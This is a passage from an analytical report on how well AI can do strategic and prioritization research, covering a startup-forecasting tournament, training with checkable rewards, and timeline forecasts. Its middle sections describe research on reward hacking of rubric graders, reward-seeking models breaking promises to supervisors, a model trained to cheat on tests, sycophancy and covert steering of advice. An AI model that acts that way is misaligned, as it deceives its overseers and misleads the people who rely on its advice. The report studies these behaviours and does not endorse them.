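| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the evidence for it may be weaker than that p-value suggests, because the model was the best of 19 and the investor was the best of only three. Still, the larger GPT-5 models also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one model scoring high by chance.

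The human competition was not very strong. The investors were students or recent graduates of a business school, though they had worked in areas such as venture capital and consulting. The managers' ranking is based on little more than one judgment per comparison, each from a person who saw only six of the projects. The summaries also left out the photos and videos that real backers see, which a person might judge better than a model. The test shows that models can get more out of a short text than these people could, but it doesn't show that they would beat a professional investor who can meet the inventors.

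It would also have been hard to choose the right model beforehand. The Claude models came near the bottom of the AI ranking, though they were among the best on most general benchmarks. One small Gemma model did better than a version several times its size. With only 30 projects, some of these differences are probably noise.

### When adding human judgment does not help

Teams that combined human and AI rankings did not beat the best model alone, and neither did groups of models or groups of people. Averaging forecasts helped the bots in FutureEval, but averaging works best when the forecasters are about equally good. Here, the people's rankings were much less accurate than the best model's.

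The effect of averaging two rankings depends on how similar they are. If they have correlations of 0.74 and 0.45 with the outcome, and a correlation of r with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of roughly

(0.74 + 0.45) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

In the tournament, the correlations between the investors' rankings and the top models' rankings ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. The average of the two rankings would score 0.77 at r = 0.2, slightly better than the model alone, but 0.69 at r = 0.5, which is worse. Averaging the best model's ranking with one as weak as the managers' would lower its score to about 0.60 even at r = 0.2.

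Csaszar and colleagues' result shows that giving every opinion equal weight can waste a good adviser's judgment, and that a funder needs a track record to know whose judgment is good. It does not show that a funder should ignore human advisers, because the mixed teams were compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody knew that model would win until the results were in. Someone who had relied on one of the weaker models might have done better by adding the best investor's opinion.

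### From ventures to causes

The tournament resembles the funder's problem in that there are many options, there is little information, and most of the options will turn out to be mediocre. But success for every Kickstarter project was measured by the amount of money it raised. Projects A, B and C have no shared measure of success, so any ranking of them also depends on how much a hen's suffering counts.

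The models may also have had an advantage in predicting Kickstarter fundraising because it depends on what people like. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that language models can predict how people will respond to something new because they have learned from a vast number of earlier responses. This would not help them as much in judging whether Project B prevents a pandemic, which depends on viruses, laboratories and governments. No model has learned from thousands of cases in which people prevented a pandemic or failed to.

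Some strategy scholars doubt that prediction is the core of strategy. They argue that the best strategies come from a new theory about what is possible, and that existing data cannot contain such a theory. The tournament weakens the broadest version of this argument, because the models did well on new products. But it didn't require anyone to propose a project beyond the 30 provided. In prioritization research, the most valuable contribution may be an option that was not on the list, such as paying a laboratory to publish its accident records instead of funding either A or B.

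A mostly accurate ranking can also contain a serious mistake. Suppose one of 30 projects is worth more than the other 29 combined, and a model ranks it third but puts the others in the right order. The model has ordered 433 of the 435 pairs correctly, but a funder who can afford only one project and follows the ranking will miss more than half of the total value. Large differences in value between causes are plausible, as in the earlier example with hens.

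The tournament also did not measure how much difference a funder's own money would make. The models gave the highest ranks to the projects they predicted would attract the most money from other people. A charitable funder that used the same ranking to choose its grants would tend to support the projects that need its help least.

A closer test would start with the choice of questions. A foundation could ask an AI system and a group of experts which questions it should investigate, then spend the same amount on questions from each list without telling the researchers which list each question came from. A few years later, outside judges could assess how often the answers had changed a grant. This would show whether the AI system had found questions that mattered to the foundation's decisions, but not whether the new grants were better than the old ones.

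## Why is AI better at checkable work than at judgment, and will the gap close?

AI is better at checkable work mainly because of how developers train it. A model can attempt coding problems thousands of times while a program marks each attempt right or wrong, but nobody can mark thousands of answers about which project a funder should support. Developers can use the opinion of a person or another model instead, but the model being trained may then learn to please its grader. The gap will probably shrink on questions where outcomes or experts can show reasonably well which answers were good, and it will probably last longest where the outcome never becomes known and experts disagree.

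### What training needs

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better proofs. The model makes 64 attempts at a problem, and a proof checker gives each attempt a 1 if the proof is valid and a 0 if it isn't. The training software then adjusts the model to make outputs like the successful attempts more likely and outputs like the failed ones less likely. After thousands of such problems, the model may usually solve a kind of problem it used to solve one time in fifty.

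This only works if some attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of success, 64 attempts will include at least one success 73% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, that happens less than 1% of the time, and the model has almost nothing to learn from.

The rewards also have to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields in which a program can check answers, including mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions whose answers are in a database. Even in these fields, a model can exploit gaps in the check, for example by writing code that passes the tests but fails in cases they don't cover.

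Strategic advice can't be checked this way. A developer could ask a model for 64 memos on whether a funder should fund Project A or Project B. But if the funder chose B and no pandemic came, rewarding the memos that favored B would mostly reward luck.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can cope with some wrong rewards, which is plausible if the mistakes are random. Suppose a grader compares two kinds of memo and prefers the better kind only 60% of the time. After about 100 comparisons, the better kind will typically be ahead by two standard errors. But systematic mistakes don't average out. If the grader prefers long memos, training on 10,000 comparisons will only make the model more likely to write long memos.

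### When a checklist supplies the reward

For open-ended tasks, developers often write a checklist of criteria for each question and have another model decide which ones an answer meets. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. A checklist for a memo on Project B might give three points for estimating the chance of a pandemic, two for explaining how B would lower it, and one for naming a risk. A memo that does only the first two gets a reward of 5/6, even if its estimate is poor.

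*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used such rewards to train a small model on medical and science questions. The grader was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies rechecked the criteria the trained model had newly earned credit for. With the weak grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

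The graders made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for a claim the answer never made, or for being on roughly the right topic. If a criterion asked for an estimate of B's effect and evidence for it, a weak grader might accept the estimate alone.

A better grader did not make up for a poor checklist. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who rated each answer as a whole preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the judges were AI models and the trained model was old, so the effect may be smaller in today's leading systems. Still, a checklist for strategic memos would have the same weakness, because it is much easier to require an estimate of B's effect than to write a criterion for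 whether the estimate is right.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that models game checklists, and proposes a one-line change to the reward that reduces the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the tricks that models learn from such rewards.

### Learning to please the grader

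Besides individual tricks, a model may learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

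The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set what the grader rewards against what the developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which claimed that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that claimed the reverse. If the documents had mentioned only what the grader rewards, a model might have taken that to be what its developers wanted too, and complied for that reason.

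Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

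The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Nobody has run the same test on strategic advice, and safety training might reduce the effect. But Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On a neutral question of programming style, the grader's supposed preferences shifted the original model's behavior by 33 points and the cheating model's by 86. The documents didn't mention cheating, so the model seems to have learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders. A second cheating model showed a much smaller increase, from 2 points to 15. If this tendency carries over to advice, a funder could get a memo that would have scored well in training instead of the most accurate one.

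### Why an expert may miss flattery

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the best-known way to please a grader. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that people, and the models that stand in for them during training, sometimes rate a polished, agreeable answer above a correct but unwelcome one. Training on their ratings therefore rewards agreement. When an AI wrongly agrees with a user about code, failed tests will reveal the mistake, but there is no similar check on advice to a funder.

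*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also describe forms of flattery that are less obvious than praise and open agreement, and that could easily appear in a memo on Project B.

| Form | Example | Why a reviewer might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Building on a flawed premise | The funder asks which laboratories to inspect, and the memo never asks whether laboratories are the main risk | It answers the question |
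| Omission | The memo leaves out that another foundation may pay for B | Every sentence is true |
| Matching the user's certainty | The funder sounds sure that B lowers the risk by 0.03 points, so the memo gives no range | Confidence looks like expertise |
| Implicit agreement | The memo covers both projects but steers the reader toward the funder's favorite | It looks balanced |
| Unwarranted deference | The memo leaves the value of a hen's life to the funder and ignores a mistake in the funder's reasoning | It looks respectful |

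Expertise gives limited protection against sycophancy, because a model can flatter experts' opinions too. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites research on people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, they come to trust like-minded sources too much.

Suppose the funder is 50% sure that B is the better project. If an honest adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees, the funder should become 80% sure. A flattering adviser might agree 95% of the time when the funder is right and 70% of the time when the funder is wrong. If this adviser agrees, the funder should become only 58% sure, so a funder who mistakes the flattering adviser for the honest one will be much too confident. The flattering adviser's disagreement would be valuable, because it should lower the funder's confidence to 14%.

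Flattery may do less practical harm than this suggests. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model was measurably flattering, yet its advice brought people's choices closer together on average and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. A more flattering version brought choices together less. But the advice also made people more confident, and for a choice like A or B, nobody can check whether they became more accurate too. The paper also allows that flattery could do more harm on questions tied to people's identity, which may include choosing a cause to support.

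*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that models also covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. Unlike flattery, which leaves funders with their different opinions, this steering could push them all the same way.

A tester could check for flattery by telling one copy of a model that the funder favors A and another that the funder favors B. If the recommendation changes to match the funder's opinion, the model is flattering the funder. If it stays the same, flattery is probably not the problem, but the model may still be steering the funder, which only a comparison with independent advice could show.

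### Is there a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents handled the engineering in two machine learning projects but wrote papers that experts rejected.

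That study shows a gap but not whether it is growing, because the researchers tested agents at only one point in time. Some other evidence suggests that it isn't growing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of their research tasks, Claude Opus 5 was about nine times as efficient as Claude Opus 4.5, compared with eight times when both could see it, so the newer model had improved about as much without a visible score as with one. But four tasks is a very small sample, and the models still knew what problem they had to solve.

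In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, Kapoor and Narayanan write that their coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into their early conclusions and could not use criticism. The second problem seems easier to fix, perhaps with software that makes an agent start over. The essay leaves open how quickly better software and more targeted training could help. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for their position in this debate, which could influence their research.

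If experts in future rounds of the test begin to accept the agents' papers in blind review, and do so about as fast as agents improve at coding, the gap is not growing. If checkable scores keep rising for another year or two while the papers don't improve, Kapoor and colleagues will have much better evidence than they do now that the gap is growing.

### Are language models built for conventional wisdom?

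*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) argues that the limit comes from how language models work. A model learns to predict text, so it gives the highest probability to ideas that appear often in its training data, and it rarely writes unlikely ones. It is therefore excellent at summarizing what people already think, but poor at proposing something that contradicts it.

McBride's main example is the first iPhone. In 2006, nearly everyone in the industry agreed that a good phone needed a physical keyboard, a removable battery, a simplified operating system, a plastic screen and the fastest available network. Apple rejected all five. McBride argues that a model trained on the text of 2006 would have suggested a slightly better BlackBerry.

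McBride concludes that current language models "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". The claim about science is already wrong, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. McBride doesn't consider what happens when a model can make many attempts and something reliable checks them. Suppose a model gives each of the iPhone's five unusual features a 10% chance, independently of the others. On average, one in 100,000 of its designs will have all five. Someone with a perfect test for good phones could generate a million designs and expect to find about ten with all five features. Training the model on that test would also make it more likely to propose such designs.

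No such test existed in 2006, and none exists for strategy now. McBride considers the objection that a user could tell a model to reject conventional wisdom, and replies that the user would not know which part to reject. That is a good reply, but it implies that the obstacle is the lack of a check rather than the way the model produces text. So McBride's argument gives little reason to expect a permanent gap beyond the one training already explains.

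The argument does point to a danger for prioritization research, because a model left to its defaults may recommend the causes that people write about most. It would fail for strategy too if a model with no automatic check to guide it proposed a priority that most experts dismissed at first but accepted after later evidence or arguments.

McBride also points out that much strategic knowledge, such as a company's confidential plans or an executive's sense of a market, is not in any text, so more training on public text can't supply it. But a human analyst would not know about another foundation's private plan to fund B either, and anyone who did could tell the model.

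### Can forecasts and expert ratings supply the reward?

Forecasts are the most promising source of rewards for judgment, because their scores depend on what eventually happens, not on anyone's approval. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, while one who says 50% to please a client can expect a worse score of 0.25 (lower is better). Developers could also train on past events without waiting for results, provided they hid the outcomes from the model.

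However, such rewards come from common, near-term events. In the earlier example, a mistake about B's effect could send the money to the wrong project while barely changing the Brier score. Training on forecasts would help with B only if the skill carried over from ordinary questions to questions about small effects and distant events.

A developer could test this with the Forecasting Research Institute's replayed games by training a model on ordinary forecasts, then checking whether it had improved at predicting the effect of a single change in a game. If only its ordinary forecasts improved, this part of the case for a closing gap would be much weaker. There is already one reason for doubt, because Merrill and colleagues found that models with higher general ability made worse long-range forecasts when rapid growth later reversed.

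Developers could use expert ratings to reward arguments that no event will settle, but people are too slow to rate every attempt. If an expert took half an hour to rate each attempt, rating 64 attempts at each of 10,000 questions would take 320,000 hours, or about 160 years of full-time work. Developers would more likely use a small set of expert ratings to build and test an AI grader, which would then rate the rest. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the stronger grader's mistakes did not become more common as training went on, which is encouraging for this approach.

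Disagreements among experts limit what such a grader can learn. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Random disagreement of this kind mostly slows training. Assumptions that the experts share are a worse problem, because a model would learn them along with the experts' good judgment.

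A developer could test whether such training had worked by asking new experts who had not seen the checklist to compare memos from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. If the experts preferred the older memos, as the AI judges did in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the higher scores would not mean better advice.

### Is strategic thinking unusually hard?

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen doubts that strategic thinking is much harder to automate than other work. The public intellectuals and forecasters whom Gooen's community trusts most work mainly by carefully analyzing public information, which a model can also do. Gooen says that most business executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, so they probably owe their positions to other skills and may be easier to outperform at strategy than they seem. If Gooen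 is right, AI might soon outperform many of the people who now make strategic decisions, but its advice could still be too unreliable for a funder to follow without review.

Gooen also questions the idea that AI improves only where people can check the results. Programs can't fully verify whether code is simple, well documented and easy to maintain, yet models are getting better at writing such code. This is good evidence that some judgment improves along with checkable skills. But elegant code must also run, so tests still catch many mistakes, while a well-written memo can be wrong about its central claim without failing any test. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work, which suggests that the qualities tests don't measure lag behind.

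Some of Gooen's proposed checks would be new sources of feedback. A tester could have a model predict what particular experts will conclude about a strategic question after thinking it over, then compare the prediction with their answers. They could also have models play strategy games such as *Civilization*, check whether their arguments are consistent, or require a detailed justification for every surprising claim. These checks are all proxies, but Gooen points out that most of the feedback human strategists get is too.

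General ability seems to carry over to judgment to some extent, since models have also been improving on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. But Claude Fable 5's relatively low score on that index shows that the link is loose. Gooen's view would look much weaker if progress on such tests stalled for a year or more while coding and mathematics kept improving, or if models did well on all the proposed checks and experts still found their advice poor.

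One proposal in the comments on Gooen's post is to have a highly trusted future AI system grade today's strategies, perhaps in ten years. That system could use a decade of evidence that today's experts don't have. But if its developers had trained it on the approval of similar experts, it might reward the same mistakes.

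## What do the trends suggest about when AI will be good enough?

If recent trends continue, AI agents will succeed at about half of well-defined 1,000-hour projects between spring 2028 and summer 2029. AI systems have already caught up with experts in tests of forecasting and of choosing experiments. But no trend shows when AI will be good enough for prioritization research as a whole, because nobody has tracked some of the abilities it needs, such as picking the right question. Some well-known forecasters nonetheless expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

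### What an extrapolation needs

To extrapolate a date, a forecaster needs a measure of ability, a curve fitted to past results, a threshold, and a reason to think crossing it matters.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose agents could handle 10-hour projects a year ago and can handle 20-hour projects now. Those two data points fit both growth of 10 hours a year and doubling every year, but agents would take 98 years to reach 1,000-hour projects at the first rate and less than six at the second.

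*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no AI benchmark works like a thermometer, where every degree is the same size. A small increase in a score can reflect a huge gain in ability, so a steady rise in scores does not show that ability is improving steadily.

Thresholds are often guesses. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has tried to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, had assumed that this would take agents with an 80% time horizon of three years. He lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Given the four-month doubling time he was using, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In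 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon was the right threshold, or whether any finite one was.

### Forecasting: a projection that came true

Forecasting is the one ability for which a projected date can already be checked. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the linear trend in past scores on its benchmark, ForecastBench, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had likely matched them, a few months ahead of the central estimate.

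The same method would have failed badly on FutureEval. The bots fell further behind the professionals between 2024 and mid-2025, and extending that trend would have implied that they would never catch up, but the gap had almost closed by spring 2026.

Expert judgment didn't do better than the straight line. In 2025, de Neufville suspected that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He changed his mind after they began to solve important open math problems. He also came to think that judgment matters less in forecasting than he had believed, since people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long, and an AI system can do that analysis.

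This success is little evidence of when AI will be able to estimate the effect of Project B, because the projection was about ordinary questions and AI systems have done worse on conditional ones. Nobody has published a series of scores on conditional or causal questions that could be extrapolated. Crossing the threshold on ForecastBench therefore mattered less for the funder than the word "parity" suggests.

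### Conceptual reasoning: about a year to the ceiling

Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues saw no sign of flattening as of August 2026. The best model at that time scored about 17 points below the estimated ceiling of 91.

Models will probably reach the limits of the three tests in the index at different times. They have nearly done so on DTBench, the decision theory test. For LMCA, the test of judging arguments, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August that scores would start to saturate around August 2027. They were very uncertain about when this would happen on ACCoRD, the consistency test.

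If the estimate for LMCA is right, the best models will by then score close to the test's ceiling, and the line will have to flatten. Someone who saw only the chart might mistake this limit of the test for a halt in AI progress.

A funder could reasonably expect AI to be about as good as these experts at grading single arguments by late 2027. The estimate doesn't cover writing good arguments or deciding how much a hen's pain should count relative to a human life, and there is no trend for either.

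### Research taste: three trends from the same tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose machine learning experiments, and their results give very different dates depending on the measure.

The leading models' efficiency, measured by how little computing they need to match the best human expert, has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Claude Opus 5.5 is already 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Another year at the recent pace would bring four more doublings, to about 37 times the experts' efficiency (12 to about 300 times across the confidence interval). At 37 times, a model would need about an hour of computing to get as far as an expert does in 40.

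Progress looks much slower when measured by how good the final result is. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much each model and the best expert improved a deliberately weak solution. Models' scores on this measure have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant acceleration. At that rate, another year would make their improvement about 1.8 times as large.

The latest date is for predicting the results of experiments. Models now close about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030 (October 2029 to December 2031).

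A company short of chips would care most about efficiency, while a funder who wants the best possible answer would care more about the final result.

There are two reasons not to extend the three-month doubling very far. It is based on less than a year of models, so a two-year extrapolation would cover more than twice the period of the data. The test also doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their forecasts are upper bounds if that ability improves more slowly.

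Some new evidence suggests that AI's ability to choose research questions lags behind its ability to design studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is a single measurement from November 2026, so it shows a gap but not how fast the gap is closing.

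### From a 40-hour task to a 1,000-hour project

The longest-running and best-known trend is in the length of the projects that agents can carry out. As of November 2026, the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a 40-hour work week. A serious study might take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

Getting from 40 hours to 1,000 requires a 25-fold increase, or about 4.64 doublings. Faisal reports a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, and at that pace the increase would take about 17 months. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 32 months.

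Half of all attempts would still fail at that point. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon the more useful number for deciding how much work to hand over without review. If the 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, today's best agents have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours and need 7.1 doublings. But METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 10. With that ratio, today's best agents have an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and need eight doublings.

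| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours at 50% success | 4.6 | 17 months (spring 2028) | 32 months (summer 2029) |
| 1,000 hours at 80%, with GPT-5's ratio | 7.1 | 26 months (early 2029) | 50 months (early 2031) |
| 1,000 hours at 80%, with Opus 4.6's ratio | 8.0 | 29 months (spring 2029) | 56 months (summer 2031) |
| 1,000 hours at 99%, extending GPT-5's curve | 12.8 | 46 months (fall 2030) | 90 months (spring 2034) |
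| 1,000 hours at 80%, starting from OpenAI's internal 12 minutes | 12.3 | 44 months (summer 2030) | 86 months (early 2034) |

The dates are calculated from November 2026, assuming that the doubling time stays constant and is the same at every level of reliability. METR has found very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher levels.

The forecast depends less on today's horizon than on how fast it doubles. If the true horizon today is 30 hours instead of 40, the estimate rises from 17 months to 18, and if it is 50 hours, the estimate falls to 16. Raising the threshold also has little effect, since a 2,000-hour project, about a year of work, needs only one more doubling.

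The choice of tasks matters much more. The last row starts from the horizon Naam derived from OpenAI's data on its employees' tasks. Naam also found that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts, so even the dates in that row may be too early. Prioritization research probably resembles employees' messy tasks more than METR's tidy ones.

The trend's recent record gives some idea of how far off forecasts based on it are likely to be. According to Cotra, the long-run trend in January 2026 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, which was too low by at least a factor of two.

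It may also be impossible to confirm directly that agents have reached a time horizon of 1,000 hours. METR times people on its tasks, and a single human attempt at a 1,000-hour task would take half a year and cost $119,000 at the hourly rate of $119 that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts. By the time a few people had finished, the agents' time horizon would have doubled once or twice more.

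### Why the dates cannot simply be combined

A funder who wants a complete study without human help needs every ability at once, so the date that matters is the latest of these, not their average of about 2028. An agent that forecasts very well and works for 1,000 hours without losing track could still spend those hours on the wrong question.

Even if each ability had a forecast date, the chance that all of them will be ready by a given year could be far lower than the chance for any one. Suppose each of the six abilities has a 50% chance of being good enough by the end of 2028. If they develop independently, the chance that all six are ready is 1 in 64, or less than 2%. If they all depend on the same general progress, it could be as high as 50%. The actual chance is probably in between, because models have improved in many areas together but not at the same pace.

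| Ability | Latest evidence on timing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Tests too different to form a trend | How well agents choose reliable sources |
| Forecasting | Rough parity on common questions in 2026 | Rare and distant events |
| Estimating the effect of an action | No trend | Almost everything the funder needs |
| Weighing arguments about values | LMCA starting to saturate around August 2027 | Turning arguments into a decision |
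| Keeping a long investigation coherent | 1,000 hours at 50% between spring 2028 and summer 2029 | Projects without tests to pass |
| Noticing which question matters most | No trend | Nearly everything, since the progress measured so far is in choosing experiments |

A saturated test also doesn't prove competence. A model can reach the ceiling on LMCA while sharing the raters' mistakes. And because test writers tend to choose questions they can score, a test can saturate while models remain poor at the ability people care about.

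But an expert can fill the gaps, so the ability that improves most slowly does not have to delay every use of AI. Someone who knows which question to ask could benefit as soon as AI can make better forecasts or complete longer projects. The missing trends matter most to a funder who hopes to trust a system's recommendation without review.

### Is progress speeding up?

All of these dates would come sooner if AI were speeding up its own development. The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

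Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

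The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Different methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

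METR guessed that AI is causing about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from recent models, so it already includes much of the speedup, and halving the 17 months because of this finding would be a mistake. Only further acceleration would bring the date forward. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach 1,000 hours in about 14 months.

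Growth could slow instead. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but this gets harder as the share grows. If the next three doublings took 3.6 months each and the rest took seven months each, agents would reach 1,000 hours in about 22 months, or fall 2028.

There is little evidence that judgment is improving faster too. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI found a speedup mainly in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, but it had too little older data on that test to rule one out. AI that speeds up AI research could eventually help developers find better ways to train judgment, but nobody has measured this effect.

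### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project published its latest forecasts on November 10, 2026, mostly in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

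They calculated the date for the AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only scenarios that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much each gain in general ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
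| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on recent data from the same company. The full model depends especially on METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase to a 1.9-fold pace, it contributes a speedup of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. With METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, the same calculation gives only about 1.3. But most of the simpler methods ignore further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late.

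The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. By July, their estimate was closer to 75%. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. At that time, the group's most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. When METR's report suggested that it was, they moved their forecasts about a year earlier. The group was right to respond to the evidence, but another surprise could easily move the date by a year again.

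Naam thinks the group's forecasts are far too early, because the tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies. Jaffe and Sherburn show that such models are sensitive to a single input. When they put their own growth rate for research taste into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

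A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be good enough for the funder. It would work mainly on AI, where experiments show within days or weeks whether an idea helps. It could surpass every human at that work and still be unable to judge Project B. The forecast that AI will outperform experts at virtually all tasks is more relevant, since those tasks would presumably include prioritization. But Lifland and colleagues are much less sure that this will happen before 2028.

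Forethought's *Which questions can't we punt?* contains the only forecast here that is specifically about strategic research. Forethought roughly guesses that capacity for this research will be 100 times as large in about 5 years, with a range of something like 1.5 to 15 years. Counted from the end of 2026, that would be late 2031, with a range from mid-2028 to late 2041. Forethought calls the figure "eyeballed", and it does not come from a fitted trend.

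A 100-fold increase is 6.64 doublings. At a steady rate, capacity would have to double every 2.7 months to grow that much in 1.5 years, every 9 months to do so in 5 years, and every 27 months to do so in 15 years. Forethought's central guess therefore implies slower growth than METR's recent trend, while its early end implies slightly faster growth.

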